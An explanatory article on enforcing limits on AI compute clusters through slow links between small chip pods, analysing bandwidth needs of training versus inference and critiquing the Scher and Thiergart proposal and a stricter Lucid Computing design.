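# Facility-level technical measures for enforcing limits on AI compute clusters

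## How AI chips are wired together, and what a cluster limit restricts

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that exchange data over very fast links. The same chips can then run the trained model for users, which needs far less traffic between them. Facility-level limits on AI clusters use this difference. They are physical arrangements inside a data centre, such as slow links between small groups of chips, that let it serve users but make it poorly suited to training a large new model.

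Most of the thinking behind these measures concerns agreements between states. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the governments of the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping to an AI agreement, such as a promise not to carry out large training runs. Neither would want to open its code, data or models to the other's inspectors, but cables and switches are easier to show. If the links in a hall are too slow for a large training run, the verifier (the party that checks compliance) has evidence that the operator (the party that runs the data centre) is not conducting one there, and the operator can keep using its existing models. Scher and Thiergart want slow links to make large training runs take so long, perhaps a hundred times longer than on the same chips with normal links, that cheating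 is no longer worthwhile. They do not expect slow links to make such runs impossible. A national regulator could use the same measures on companies.

### From the chip to the site

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that does the arithmetic for AI models. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), and NVIDIA is the largest supplier. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU (tensor processing unit). The interconnect is the set of links, cables and switches that carries data between accelerators, and bandwidth is the amount of data it carries per second.

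Network engineers measure bandwidth in bits (b) per second, and chip designers usually measure it in bytes (B) per second. A byte is eight bits, so 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) is the same speed as 100 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and 1 Mb/s is the same as 125 KB/s. Each prefix in the series kilo, mega, giga, tera, peta is a thousand times the one before. Manufacturers often add the two directions of a link together, which doubles the number.

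A typical AI server has eight accelerators, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. NVIDIA now connects 72 GPUs in a rack so tightly that programmers can treat them as one large processor. In its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each GPU has 3 TB/s of bandwidth to the others. Older pages give 3.6 TB/s because NVIDIA has since lowered its targets, as Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. For traffic that leaves the rack, NVIDIA lists 0.45 TB/s per GPU, about a seventh as much.

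"Pod" is a looser term. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes a pod of 40 racks, while *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a Google training pod of 9,600 chips. In proposals for cluster limits, a pod is any group of accelerators with fast internal links that counts as one unit under the rule. These pods are much smaller, and Scher and Thiergart use 128 chips as their example.

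The next levels above the pod are the hall and the building. Meta has built clusters of 18,000 GPUs that fill entire data-centre buildings, according to Meta's *OCP Summit 2025* (2025). At this level, chips start to share links. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network in which the trunk lines between zones of a building can carry only 1/2.8 of what the chips could send if they all sent at once. Messages also take longer to arrive. A message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one between two GPUs in the same rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long.

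Companies now also connect whole sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network that links a data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, and Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the network layer that connects the buildings of a one-gigawatt cluster.

| Level | What the links join | Speed with recent hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | a chip and its own memory | 19.2 TB/s (NVIDIA Rubin) |
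| Server | usually 8 accelerators | 900 GB/s per chip (NVIDIA Hopper); 1.8 TB/s (Blackwell) |
| Rack | 72 accelerators | 3 TB/s per chip (NVIDIA Rubin) |
| Pod | a group of racks | 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s, per chip (Microsoft, Blackwell); 1.6 Tb/s, or 200 GB/s (Rubin) |
| Hall or building | zones of many racks | roughly a third of full link speed per chip when all send at once (Salpekar and colleagues) |
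| Site and beyond | buildings and regions | 16–48 Pb/s, or 2–6 PB/s, for each pair of regions (Meta) |

Bandwidth per chip falls with distance, but even at its lowest it is far above the limits in the proposals. Scher and Thiergart suggest an illustrative cap of 1 Mb/s in each direction on all traffic entering or leaving a pod. Microsoft provides 800,000 times that bandwidth to a single GPU. No operator would restrict bandwidth this much for commercial reasons, and the large ones are spending heavily to do the opposite. Google's newest network can join 134,000 chips in one fabric, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026).

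Engineers also distinguish "north-south" traffic, which runs between the data centre and the outside world, from "east-west" traffic, which runs between machines inside it. Google keeps the two largely separate, with one network inside each pod, a second across pods, and a third, the front end, for storage and general-purpose computers. A cluster limit would mainly restrict the network across pods. But Siman-Tov and Singh note that Google also uses the front end to connect sites for very large training runs, so a rule that covered only the network across pods would leave another fast path between chips.

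### Training and inference

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which Scher and Thiergart use for their calculations, has 405 billion of them. Training adjusts these weights using data. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token (a word or piece of a word), and use the errors to compute a correction for every weight. The full set of corrections is called the gradient. It is about as large as the model, which for Llama means about 810 GB at two bytes per number. The chips then apply the corrections and start on the next batch. Scher and Thiergart put one step of Llama's training at about six seconds. A normal step takes about twenty seconds in the runs on 100,000 GPUs that Salpekar and colleagues describe.

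Inference is running the finished model on a prompt to produce tokens. The weights stay fixed, so there is no gradient. Llama has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one.

The line between training and inference has become less clear. Microsoft lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation as separate workloads with different needs, and reinforcement learning includes long stretches of inference, in which the model generates text. The limits in this literature mostly target pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. Scher and Thiergart concede that an agreement may one day have to cover the later stages or inference.

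### What the chips send one another

A large training run needs far more memory and computing power than one accelerator has, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. Si, Balaji and colleagues wrote the software that moved data between chips for Meta's Llama 4 models. Their paper, *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), orders the methods of dividing work from the innermost, which needs the fastest links, to the outermost.

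Tensor parallelism is the innermost level, and it splits the arithmetic inside each layer of the model. Each chip computes part of a result, and the chips have to combine the parts before the calculation can continue. They do this within every layer, for every batch, and often can't do other work in the meantime. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack, where the links are very fast. Many recent models also use expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different specialised sub-networks ("experts") and each token's intermediate data travels to a few of these experts and back.

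Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of a model on different groups of chips. Each group sends the next one activations, the intermediate numbers that represent each token at that depth in the model, and corrections flow back. For Llama, the activations are 16,384 numbers per token, or about 33 KB, compared with about two bytes for the token itself. This traffic continues throughout each training step.

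Data parallelism is the outermost layer. Several groups of chips each hold a complete copy of the model and work on different text. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients, usually by averaging, and apply the same correction to every copy, so all copies start the next step with identical weights. The groups exchange an enormous amount of data, but only once per step, and the exchange can partly overlap with other work. It also tolerates delay, which is why Meta keeps each copy inside one zone or building and puts different copies in different buildings.

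A limit on traffic between pods mainly affects the exchange of gradients between copies of the model. Distance alone does little to slow this exchange, so the limit has to work by restricting bandwidth. If 128 chips hold one copy of Llama, each has about 6.3 GB of gradient to send, which takes roughly an eighth of a second over its own 400 Gb/s link. If all 128 have to share one 1 Gb/s line, an ordinary office-network speed, sending the gradient takes an hour and 48 minutes, compared with six seconds for the step's arithmetic. Low-communication training, in which groups exchange updates rarely or in compressed form, aims to reduce the time spent on this exchange, and much of the dispute about cluster limits is over how far it can do so.

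Every copy needs the combined gradient before it can continue, so one slow link or failure can hold up the whole run. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025), a study of training on more than 9,600 GPUs, found that the slowest link in a communicating group typically sets the group's pace. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. With conventional methods, each one stops the entire run for about 10 minutes, leaving 44 per cent of the time for useful work. Their method raises that share to 80 per cent by letting the working copies continue, still exchanging gradients at every step, while a broken one restarts.

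When a model serves users, the chips within one copy exchange data intensively, but users' requests are independent of each other, so an operator can run a thousand copies with no links between them. One copy also does not need many chips. A single Vera Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of GPU memory, enough to hold Llama's weights 25 times. Some operators spread a copy more widely. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has used units of 4 servers to read prompts and units of 18 servers to write answers, and intermediate data has to pass from one to the other. Even so, little data leaves such an installation. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, April 2026) estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs serving users sends out less than 1 Gb/s, or about 3 Mb/s per GPU. Nearly all of that is the formatting wrapped around each token, and the tokens themselves would be under one per cent.

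### Three quantities a rule can limit

"Cluster limit" can refer to any of three quantities, and the choice decides what an operator may build.

The simplest cluster limit is a cap on the number of chips that may work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted links between components as a way to enforce such a cap. Inspectors can count chips, but chips differ in computing power. For training in four-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA rates a Rubin GPU at 35 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), and Google rates its TPU 8t at 12.6, so a thousand Rubin GPUs have the rated computing power of about 2,800 TPU 8ts.

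A rule can avoid that problem by limiting total computing capacity, the number of operations per second that all the chips could perform together. Analysts often measure this in "H100-equivalents", named after an NVIDIA chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres partly through satellite images, estimates the capacity of Meta's Prometheus site at 536,000 H100-equivalents. Capacity differs from the total number of operations in a training run, which also depends on how long the run lasts.

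The third quantity is the bandwidth between chips. An operator with 100,000 accelerators in isolated pods of 128 would break almost any limit on chips per building but could still satisfy a strict limit on bandwidth. However, a limit on bandwidth between pods does not restrict a pod large enough to train a major model by itself. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives the 9,600-chip training pod a peak of 121 exaflops. At that rate, which no real run sustains, the pod would need under ten days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a model. Proposals to limit bandwidth between pods therefore also set a maximum pod size. Choosing that size is difficult because the hardware for serving users is growing too. Google's current serving pod joins up to 1,152 chips, nine times as many as the pod in Scher and Thiergart's example.

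### The measures inside the building

The simplest measure is to use slower cables or network switches between pods. Scher and Thiergart describe equipment with a physical switch that selects slow or fast traffic, and an inspector or a camera can see its position. Operators can also leave gaps between pods, so that an undeclared cable has to cross open floor, and enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A device at the pod's only exit can cap the traffic passing through it, even if the cable could carry more. Network taps copy or fingerprint the data on a link, and a verifier can later compare this record with what the operator declared.

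Most of these measures can be added to existing data centres with chips already in use, whereas the main alternative requires the manufacturer to build chips as a "fixed set" that can communicate fast only with one another. Operators can also remove retrofitted equipment, which Scher and Thiergart count as both an advantage and a drawback of their design. Governments could easily relax the limit if large training runs became safe, but a state that abandoned the agreement could restore its fast links just as easily.

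## The case for small pods with slow links between them

Scher and Thiergart propose a limit that works on chips already in use. An operator rearranges the chips it owns into small pods, keeps the links inside each pod fast and slows every link that leaves the pod. An inspector can check the arrangement without seeing any code, weights or data. This matters because in some of the situations they consider, a government would guard its model weights and designs as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

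Scher and Thiergart also discuss checks that reveal more, such as having a verifier repeat samples of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. But the operator would have to hand over its code and training records, and the two states would first have to build a data centre that both trusted with them. Slow links need some new switching equipment but no new AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart think a government could have them working in under two years.

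### Pods, switches and fast periods

A pod has to be big enough to serve a large model well. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B does not fit in the memory of one server with eight H100s, and serving is more efficient when many more chips share the work. But a much bigger pod could train a large model by itself. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 chips because Meta used 128 for each copy of the model during most of Llama's pre-training.

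In one example, the physical switch at the pod's exit has a fast setting of 400 Gb/s and a slow setting of 1 Mb/s, which is 400,000 times slower. On the slow setting, the pod can receive prompts and send answers, but it can't usefully exchange gradients with other pods.

A pod permanently on the slow setting would be useless, because loading Llama's 812 GB of weights at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days. The proposal therefore lets the operator use the fast setting at scheduled times, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, loading the model takes 16 seconds.

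A fast period could let gradients through as well as models, and Scher and Thiergart leave the details to later work. The long gap between fast periods gives some protection, because a pod could complete about 28,000 of Llama's training steps in 48 hours, whereas the longest interval between exchanges in the research they cite is 500 steps. That protection would still depend heavily on how long each fast period lasted. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a follow-up project that Scher supervised, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) suggest a tighter arrangement in which the operator would first load the weights onto a server that the verifier trusts, and the server would pass them to the pod after a check. They also point out that loading a model only moves data into the pod, while training needs data to move both ways, so a fast setting for incoming data alone would be enough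 to load models.

In the slow setting, the verifier could also set a lower cap on outgoing data than on incoming data, because a pod that mostly generates long answers sends out very little. The lower cap would hinder training, since every pod has to send its own gradients as well as receive the combined ones.

Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a cap designed for text might prevent users from generating images, audio or video. They suggest limiting most pods to text and monitoring the others more closely, though they were unsure how well this would work. Tests in 2026 eased part of the concern. The same equipment could also restrict inference. An operator with only four-chip pods and slow links between them could show that it was not running very large models efficiently.

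### The calculation for Llama 3.1 405B

Scher and Thiergart derive the 1 Mb/s figure from estimates of how much traffic training and inference each need. They try to underestimate the first and overestimate the second, so that the real gap should be wider than the one they calculate.

The training calculation uses figures from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). For most of pre-training, Meta used 16,384 H100s holding 128 copies of the model. Each training step covered about 16 million tokens, and each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a step lasted about 6.2 seconds.

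Scher and Thiergart assume the simplest way of combining gradients, in which a central server collects them from the pods and returns the average. At two bytes per gradient value, each pod has to send and receive about 812 GB every 6.2 seconds, which takes 131 GB/s in each direction. Meta used four bytes, which doubles the traffic, but Scher and Thiergart expect future runs to need only two.

The inference estimate starts from Meta's report that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 tokens of prompts per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second, or 85 KB/s at 17 bits per token. Writing answers is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, or 17 KB/s for the pod. The estimate uses the higher figure and compares it with the 45 KB/s at which each pod read text during training.

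Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. If operators could train only in the standard way, a government could set the cap almost anywhere between the two requirements.

Low-communication training removes much of that gap. Scher and Thiergart suppose that pods exchange updates only once every 100 steps and compress each update a hundredfold. Together, these changes would reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s. The evidence for that factor is thin. The experiments they rely on for less frequent exchange used models of up to 1.1 billion weights, and the compression result came from fine-tuning an existing model. They concede that multiplying the two savings is imprecise and call the adjustment "a large source of error".

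In an ordinary data centre, where communication might take up a tenth of the time, eliminating it would make training only about a tenth quicker. Under a strict cap, communication takes up more than 99 per cent of the time, so almost every reduction in traffic shortens the run. A cap therefore gives the operator a strong reason to use the methods that weaken it, and Scher and Thiergart are right to base their limit on those methods rather than on standard training.

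The cap now has to fall between the 85 KB/s that inference needs and the 13.1 MB/s that training needs. The chosen cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) gives inference about 1.5 times the bandwidth it needs and training about a hundredth. Pods that could otherwise exchange a compressed update about every ten minutes would take 18 hours for each one. Sending an uncompressed gradient would take 75 days, as would loading the model.

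Pipeline parallelism needs a separate check, because the pods exchange activations instead of full gradients. Llama's activations, with the corrections that flow back, come to about 31,000 times as much data as the tokens, a much smaller margin than 1.5 million. Scher and Thiergart imagine an operator that claims to run inference on 128 pods but trains one very deep model across them. They assume the model represents each token with only 5,000 numbers between layers, compared with Llama's 16,384. At 16 bits per number, a 1 Mb/s link carries 12.5 tokens per second. If compression and other improvements raised this a hundredfold, the run would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Llama's 2.6 million.

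That comparison makes the cap look stronger than it is. A model 128 times as deep as Llama needs far more arithmetic for each token, so it would train more slowly on any network. If it needed 128 times as much, the same chips with fast links would process only about 20,000 tokens per second. The cap would then slow training by a factor of about 16, well short of the hundredfold target. A narrower model would need less arithmetic, so the true slowdown is probably higher. Still, the pipeline case is closer to the target than the figure of 2,000 implies, and Scher and Thiergart say that a thorough limit would have to cover other forms of parallelism.

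### Why a long delay is enough

Pods can still train together slowly under any bandwidth cap above zero, so Scher and Thiergart judge the size of the delay by what a state would accept. An operator might disguise training as inference, even from inspectors who check signs such as how much power the chips draw or how busy they are, by running it 20 per cent slower or even at half speed. A determined state could tolerate that delay. At a hundredth of the speed, however, the 54-day stretch of Llama's training for which Meta published records would take about 15 years. Adding more pods would do little to shorten it, because each new pod would have the same slow link. The operator would also have to hide the run from inspectors for the whole period. Sarbakysh and Moskvin dismiss the objection that a cheat could train for longer for the same reason.

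Bandwidth caps can also help prevent the theft of a model's weights, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed, but this requires longer delays than deterring a training run. If uploading the weights from a data centre took ten hours, a thief could wait that long. But a ten-hour delay for every exchange of gradients could be enough to deter a training run, which needs a great many exchanges.

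The size of the pod also limits how long a cap can delay training. Each of the 128 pods in the Llama example can train the whole model by itself, taking 128 times as long as all of them together without a cap, so no cap can slow the run by more than that. A cap of 1 Mb/s already slows it by a factor of about 100, which means the 128 pods together achieve little more than one pod alone. A lower cap would add almost nothing, and only smaller pods would make the delay much longer. A run on 100,000 chips would involve about 780 pods, so a stricter cap could slow it much further.

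### Proving what the chips could not have done

An operator can account for its chips' time to show that it has not carried out a large training run. It lists what each group of chips did, the verifier confirms as much of the list as possible, and the operator then argues that the unconfirmed hours are too few for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting".

One kind of evidence is an affirmative claim about what the chips were doing, for example training a particular small model. The verifier can repeat part of the work to test the claim, but the claimed work may still not account for all the operations the chips performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. The verifier then has to work out whether the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations were repetition or hidden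 work.

The strongest argument for this design is that it lets a verifier rely on a negative claim, which states only what the chips could not have been doing. If a pod's links were too slow for it to take part in a large run, the verifier can set aside all of that pod's hours and concentrate on chips with fast links. Checking the cables is simpler than checking the software, and the verifier doesn't need to know which models the pod served, how efficiently it ran or whether the operator's records are complete.

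A negative claim covers only runs that need more than one pod, so its value depends on what an agreement counts as large. At the speed Meta achieved, 128 H100s would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. They would take about seven and a half months to perform 10²⁴, the level above which the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit training. Under a threshold that low, a pod of 128 chips could break the agreement without sending out any gradients, so the verifier would need to know what happened inside the pod.

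The claim is also weaker for training that consists mostly of inference, such as reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart accept that if most training compute went to generating text, capped pods could do that part at full speed. The claim would then hold for the weight updates but not for most of the computation used to train a new model.

### What has changed since 2024

Llama 3.1 405B and the calculation both date from 2024. Scher and Thiergart expected the right number to change, and several of their inputs now look very different.

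Newer models are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, and the Chinese company Moonshot lists 2.8 trillion for its Kimi K3 model, about seven times as many as Llama. A larger model has a larger gradient, which makes a bandwidth cap more effective. DeepSeek's model is also sparse, meaning that it uses only some of its weights, 49 billion, for any one token, but training still has to update all 1.6 trillion. For the same amount of text, it therefore needs about an eighth of Llama's arithmetic but produces four times as much gradient. On the same chips, and with batches of the same size, standard data-parallel training would need roughly 30 times Llama's bandwidth.

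Operators also store weights in fewer bits. DeepSeek uses four bits for the specialised sub-networks in its model. If nearly all the weights took four bits, the whole model would occupy about 800 GB, almost exactly as much as Llama at 16 bits. Loading it at 1 Mb/s would take more than ten weeks, so the link would still need fast periods.

Inference speed has changed the most. Meta's 16 GPUs read about 310 tokens per second each. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that 288 newer GPUs served the DeepSeek-R1 model at 2.49 million tokens per second, or about 8,700 each. At 17 bits per token, a pod of 128 such GPUs would need nearly 19 Mb/s. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks AI hardware, reports a peak of 12,587 tokens per second per GPU for an earlier Kimi model on a 72-GPU rack. At that rate, the pod would need more than 27 Mb/s. A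 cap of 1 Mb/s would leave most of this capacity idle unless the operator compressed the tokens.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin redid the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. They assumed a ten-second training step, a 72-GPU pod, 10,000 tokens per second per GPU and two bytes per token. The table shows their figures beside those for Llama. The last three rows for DeepSeek-R1 come from applying Scher and Thiergart's method to the new inputs.

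| | Llama 3.1 405B, 128-chip pod (2024) | DeepSeek-R1, 72-chip pod (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient per step | 812 GB | 1,342 GB |
| Time per step | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Training traffic in each direction | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Training traffic as a multiple of inference traffic | 1.5 million | about 93,000 |
| Training traffic after a 10,000-fold saving | 13.1 MB/s | 13.4 MB/s |
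| Slowdown if the cap just allows inference | about 150 | about 9 |

Standard training still needs far more bandwidth than inference. But if low-communication training can save as much communication as Scher and Thiergart allowed for, a cap high enough for today's inference would slow training by a factor of only about nine, which a state might well accept. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend a cap of 1 to 10 Mb/s. Even the top of this range is slightly below their own estimate of what inference needs, equivalent to about 11.5 Mb/s.

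Compressing the tokens could restore the original margin. Scher and Thiergart expect text to compress to less than one bit per token. At one bit, the DeepSeek-R1 pod would need 90 KB/s, which fits under 1 Mb/s, and the cap would again slow training about a hundredfold. The operator would also have to keep other data off the link, including the formatting that nacicankaya estimates makes up nearly all of today's traffic. The 1 Mb/s cap therefore still looks possible for text, but it would require more redesign of the serving software than the 2024 calculation suggests.

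The pod size of 128 has held up better as a number of chips. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit for electrically linked pods at a single rack, about 72 to 144 GPUs, but it also describes optical links that could join more than 1,152. If efficient serving came to require pods that large, the maximum slowdown would fall sharply, because a run on 16,384 chips would involve only about 14 pods and a cap on the links between them could slow it by at most a factor of 14.

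A pod of 128 chips now provides far more computing power than it once did. At NVIDIA's rating for four-bit training, 128 Rubin GPUs would perform 10²⁶ operations in about eight and a half months. No real run sustains the rated speed, and a four-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one. But even at the 41 per cent of peak that Meta achieved with Llama, the pod would take less than two years, compared with 62 years for 128 H100s. An agreement that fixed the pod size as a number of chips would therefore weaken with each new generation of hardware. One alternative, proposed in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, is to give each pod only the hardware it needs to serve the largest permitted model.

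### The objection that the limit is easy to undo

Scher and Thiergart accept that a state could leave the agreement, as the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after its domestic priorities changed, and that it could then quickly restore its fast links. They agree that a limit that has to last for decades must depend on something more permanent than networking equipment.

They reply that the same property makes the limit easy to adjust. For example, governments could lower the cap without replacing any chips if low-communication training improved. They add that other methods would also be hard to enforce against a state that openly defied them for years, since it could build its own unregulated chips in that time.

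The second part of this reply is weaker than the first. Building chips takes years, which gives other governments time to respond, whereas flipping switches would give them very little warning. The design can help show that a state is keeping to an agreement, but it does almost nothing to restrain a state that has openly left one. This is a serious drawback for governments that expect an agreement to be fragile.

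The case for an adjustable limit has grown stronger since 2024. If a manufacturer had built a 1 Mb/s limit into its chips that year, an operator with today's serving speeds and uncompressed tokens could use only about a twentieth of a pod's capacity. The parties can change a limit set in switches, but they have to negotiate each change, and faster inference will keep giving operators a reason to ask for a higher cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's procedure already lets an operator negotiate its own limit if it can show an unusually high need for bandwidth. If a verifier agreed to a higher cap every time inference became faster, without requiring better compression or smaller pods, it would gradually give up the hundredfold delay.

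## A stricter design that also controls storage and routing

If a cap on traffic has to rise as inference gets faster, governments need more than the cap to slow training. "Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification", a 2026 design by Lucid Computing, allows each pod a thousand times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart suggested, and adds three measures to compensate. Each pod gets only the memory it needs to serve the largest permitted model. The operator declares each pod's storage and keeps it under a ceiling. A router sends every user request to a pod at random, so the operator cannot choose which pod receives a given piece of data.

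A traffic shaper at each pod's exit holds data back whenever the average rate would exceed the cap. Neither the shaper nor the router needs to read the traffic. The operator and the verifier could each install their own shaper, one behind the other.

The design is meant to stop an operator from training a model larger than any it is allowed to serve, which is a narrower goal than banning all large training runs. The deterrent grows with the size of the new model.

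### Pods sized to the permitted model

The reference pod is a single rack, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. Its 72 GPUs have a total of about 13.5 TB of fast memory, and NVIDIA lists another 17 TB of slower memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors. Lucid Computing sets the largest permitted model at 6 trillion weights, its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. At one byte per weight, a model of that size takes up 6 TB of the GPUs' memory and leaves about 7 TB for users' conversations.

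The forbidden model is ten times as large, with 60 trillion weights. Training also takes more memory per weight than serving, because the chips must also store gradients and the running averages that determine the size of each correction. This training state needs 8 bytes per weight in the most compact recipe that the design considers and about 16 in the conventional one. The forbidden model would therefore need 480 to 960 TB, which would fill the GPU memory of 36 to 71 racks. If the operator used the slower memory too, 16 racks could hold 480 TB.

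These sizes are a problem for low-communication training. Methods such as DiLoCo assume that each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model. Here, one copy would extend over at least 16 pods, which would have to pass activations to one another for every token. DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies, so the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allowed for would not apply to most of the traffic between pods.

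### The cost of random delivery

Pipeline parallelism is the operator's best remaining option, with each stage of the model in a different pod. Each pod would then need to send its results to a pod that holds the next stage. The router makes this difficult because it picks the receiving pod at random from at least 100. The operator can still easily collect data from any pod, because a pod's answer goes back to whoever sent the request, but the operator cannot choose which pod receives the data it sends. Data sent to the wrong pod also uses up some of that pod's incoming bandwidth.

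The operator could improve its chances by storing each stage in many pods, but memory limits the number of copies. If a pod can hold a sixteenth of the training state, on average one pod in sixteen holds any particular stage, however finely the operator divides the model. A delivery therefore takes sixteen attempts on average.

An appendix to the design turns this reasoning into a formula for the slowdown factor:

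I ≥ τ₀ · 2(S − 1) · b / (f · β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | slowdown factor: how many times longer the run takes than on the same pods without limits | about 1,500 |
| τ₀ | tokens per second that each pod would contribute to an unrestricted run | 12,000 |
| S | number of stages | 16 |
| b | data per token that passes from one stage to the next | 32 KB |
| f | fraction of pods that hold the stage a delivery is meant for | 1/16 |
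| β | cap on each pod, in each direction | 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s) |

Sixteen stages have 15 boundaries between them. Each token crosses every boundary twice, forward as activations and back as corrections, which makes 30 crossings of 32 KB, or almost 1 MB per token. At 12,000 tokens per second, each pod would need to receive nearly 12 GB/s. The cap lets in 125 MB/s, but only a sixteenth of that, about 7.8 MB/s, reaches a pod that can use it. Dividing 12 GB/s by 7.8 MB/s gives a slowdown of about 1,500 times.

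The formula also favours the operator by assuming that no chip fails, that no pod sits idle waiting for its turn, and that calculation and communication overlap perfectly.

### The claimed floor of 350

Lucid Computing claims that its design would slow the forbidden model by a factor of at least 350, with central estimates between 1,000 and 10,000. The minimum assumes that the operator compresses activations fourfold, which reduces the example's slowdown from 1,500 to about 370. The evidence for such compression comes from fine-tuning models of up to 1.5 billion weights, so the compression may not work in a run of this size. If the operator could make eightfold compression work with an unusually narrow model, which passes less data between stages, the slowdown would drop to about 140. The appendix ultimately claims a slowdown of only 100.

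The company generated the appendix with Claude's Deep Research, an AI research tool, and at least one important input is wrong. The figure of 12,000 tokens per second assumes that the rack sustains 40 per cent of 720 petaflops, NVIDIA's rating for eight-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA quotes such ratings "with sparsity", as it explains on the page for the successor rack, meaning that the chip skips numbers known to be zero. Ordinary training cannot use this shortcut. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives 5 petaflops per GPU without sparsity, or 360 for the rack. At that rate τ₀ is 6,000, and every slowdown factor halves. The floor falls from 350 to 175, and the most pessimistic case from 140 to 70.

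The mistake matters less than it seems to, because a forbidden run would take just as long. Under the cap, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data, so their speed hardly affects the length of the run. In the appendix's example, a secret fleet of 10,000 pods, or 720,000 GPUs, trains a model on 40 trillion tokens. With fourfold compression, the run would take about four years and use GPU time worth $50–100 billion. The correction changes only the comparison with an unrestricted run, which would take the same fleet about eight days instead of four. Faster chips would likewise raise the slowdown factor without delaying a forbidden run. A verifier should therefore consider not only the slowdown factor but also how many years a forbidden run would take on the pods an operator actually has.

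The slowdown is inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 Gb/s would divide every figure by ten. Memory has a stronger effect. Doubling a pod's memory halves the number of stages it needs and doubles the chance that a random delivery is useful, which together divide the slowdown by about four. NVIDIA's newer GB300 rack has 37 TB of fast and slower memory combined, enough for 13 racks to hold the training state, and would lower the example's figure from 1,500 to about 980. Extra drives would have a similar effect, although moving tens of terabytes to and from them at every step would keep the chips waiting. The design therefore requires operators to declare each pod's storage, keep it under a ceiling (the reference pod has 4 TB) and open it to inspection.

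The size of the forbidden model matters just as much. For a model of 12 trillion weights, twice the permitted size, with the same amount of data per token between stages, the formula gives a slowdown of about 300-fold. Fourfold compression reduces this to 75-fold, and correcting the chip speed reduces it further to 37-fold. The design is much better at preventing a tenfold increase in size than a doubling, and developers may well find a doubling worthwhile.

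### Why the cap is a thousand times looser

Both caps come from an estimate of how much traffic a busy pod needs to serve users. Lucid Computing wanted a cap that a compliant operator would never notice, and it made more generous assumptions at every step.

| | 1 Mb/s cap (Scher and Thiergart) | 1 Gb/s cap (Lucid Computing) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens a pod reads per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 |
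| Data per token | 17 bits | 4 bytes | 1.9 |
| Allowance for encryption and formatting | none | 3 times | 3 |
| Allowance for images in prompts | none | raises the total from 5.4 to 60 MB/s | 11 |
| Headroom above the estimate | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 |
| Cap | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s | 1,000 |

Only the first row reflects faster hardware and software, and the sparsity mistake also inflates that row. Without the mistake, a pod would read about 225,000 tokens per second. The parties could then halve the cap and keep the same headroom, which would return the slowdown factors to their published values and make the forbidden run take eight years.

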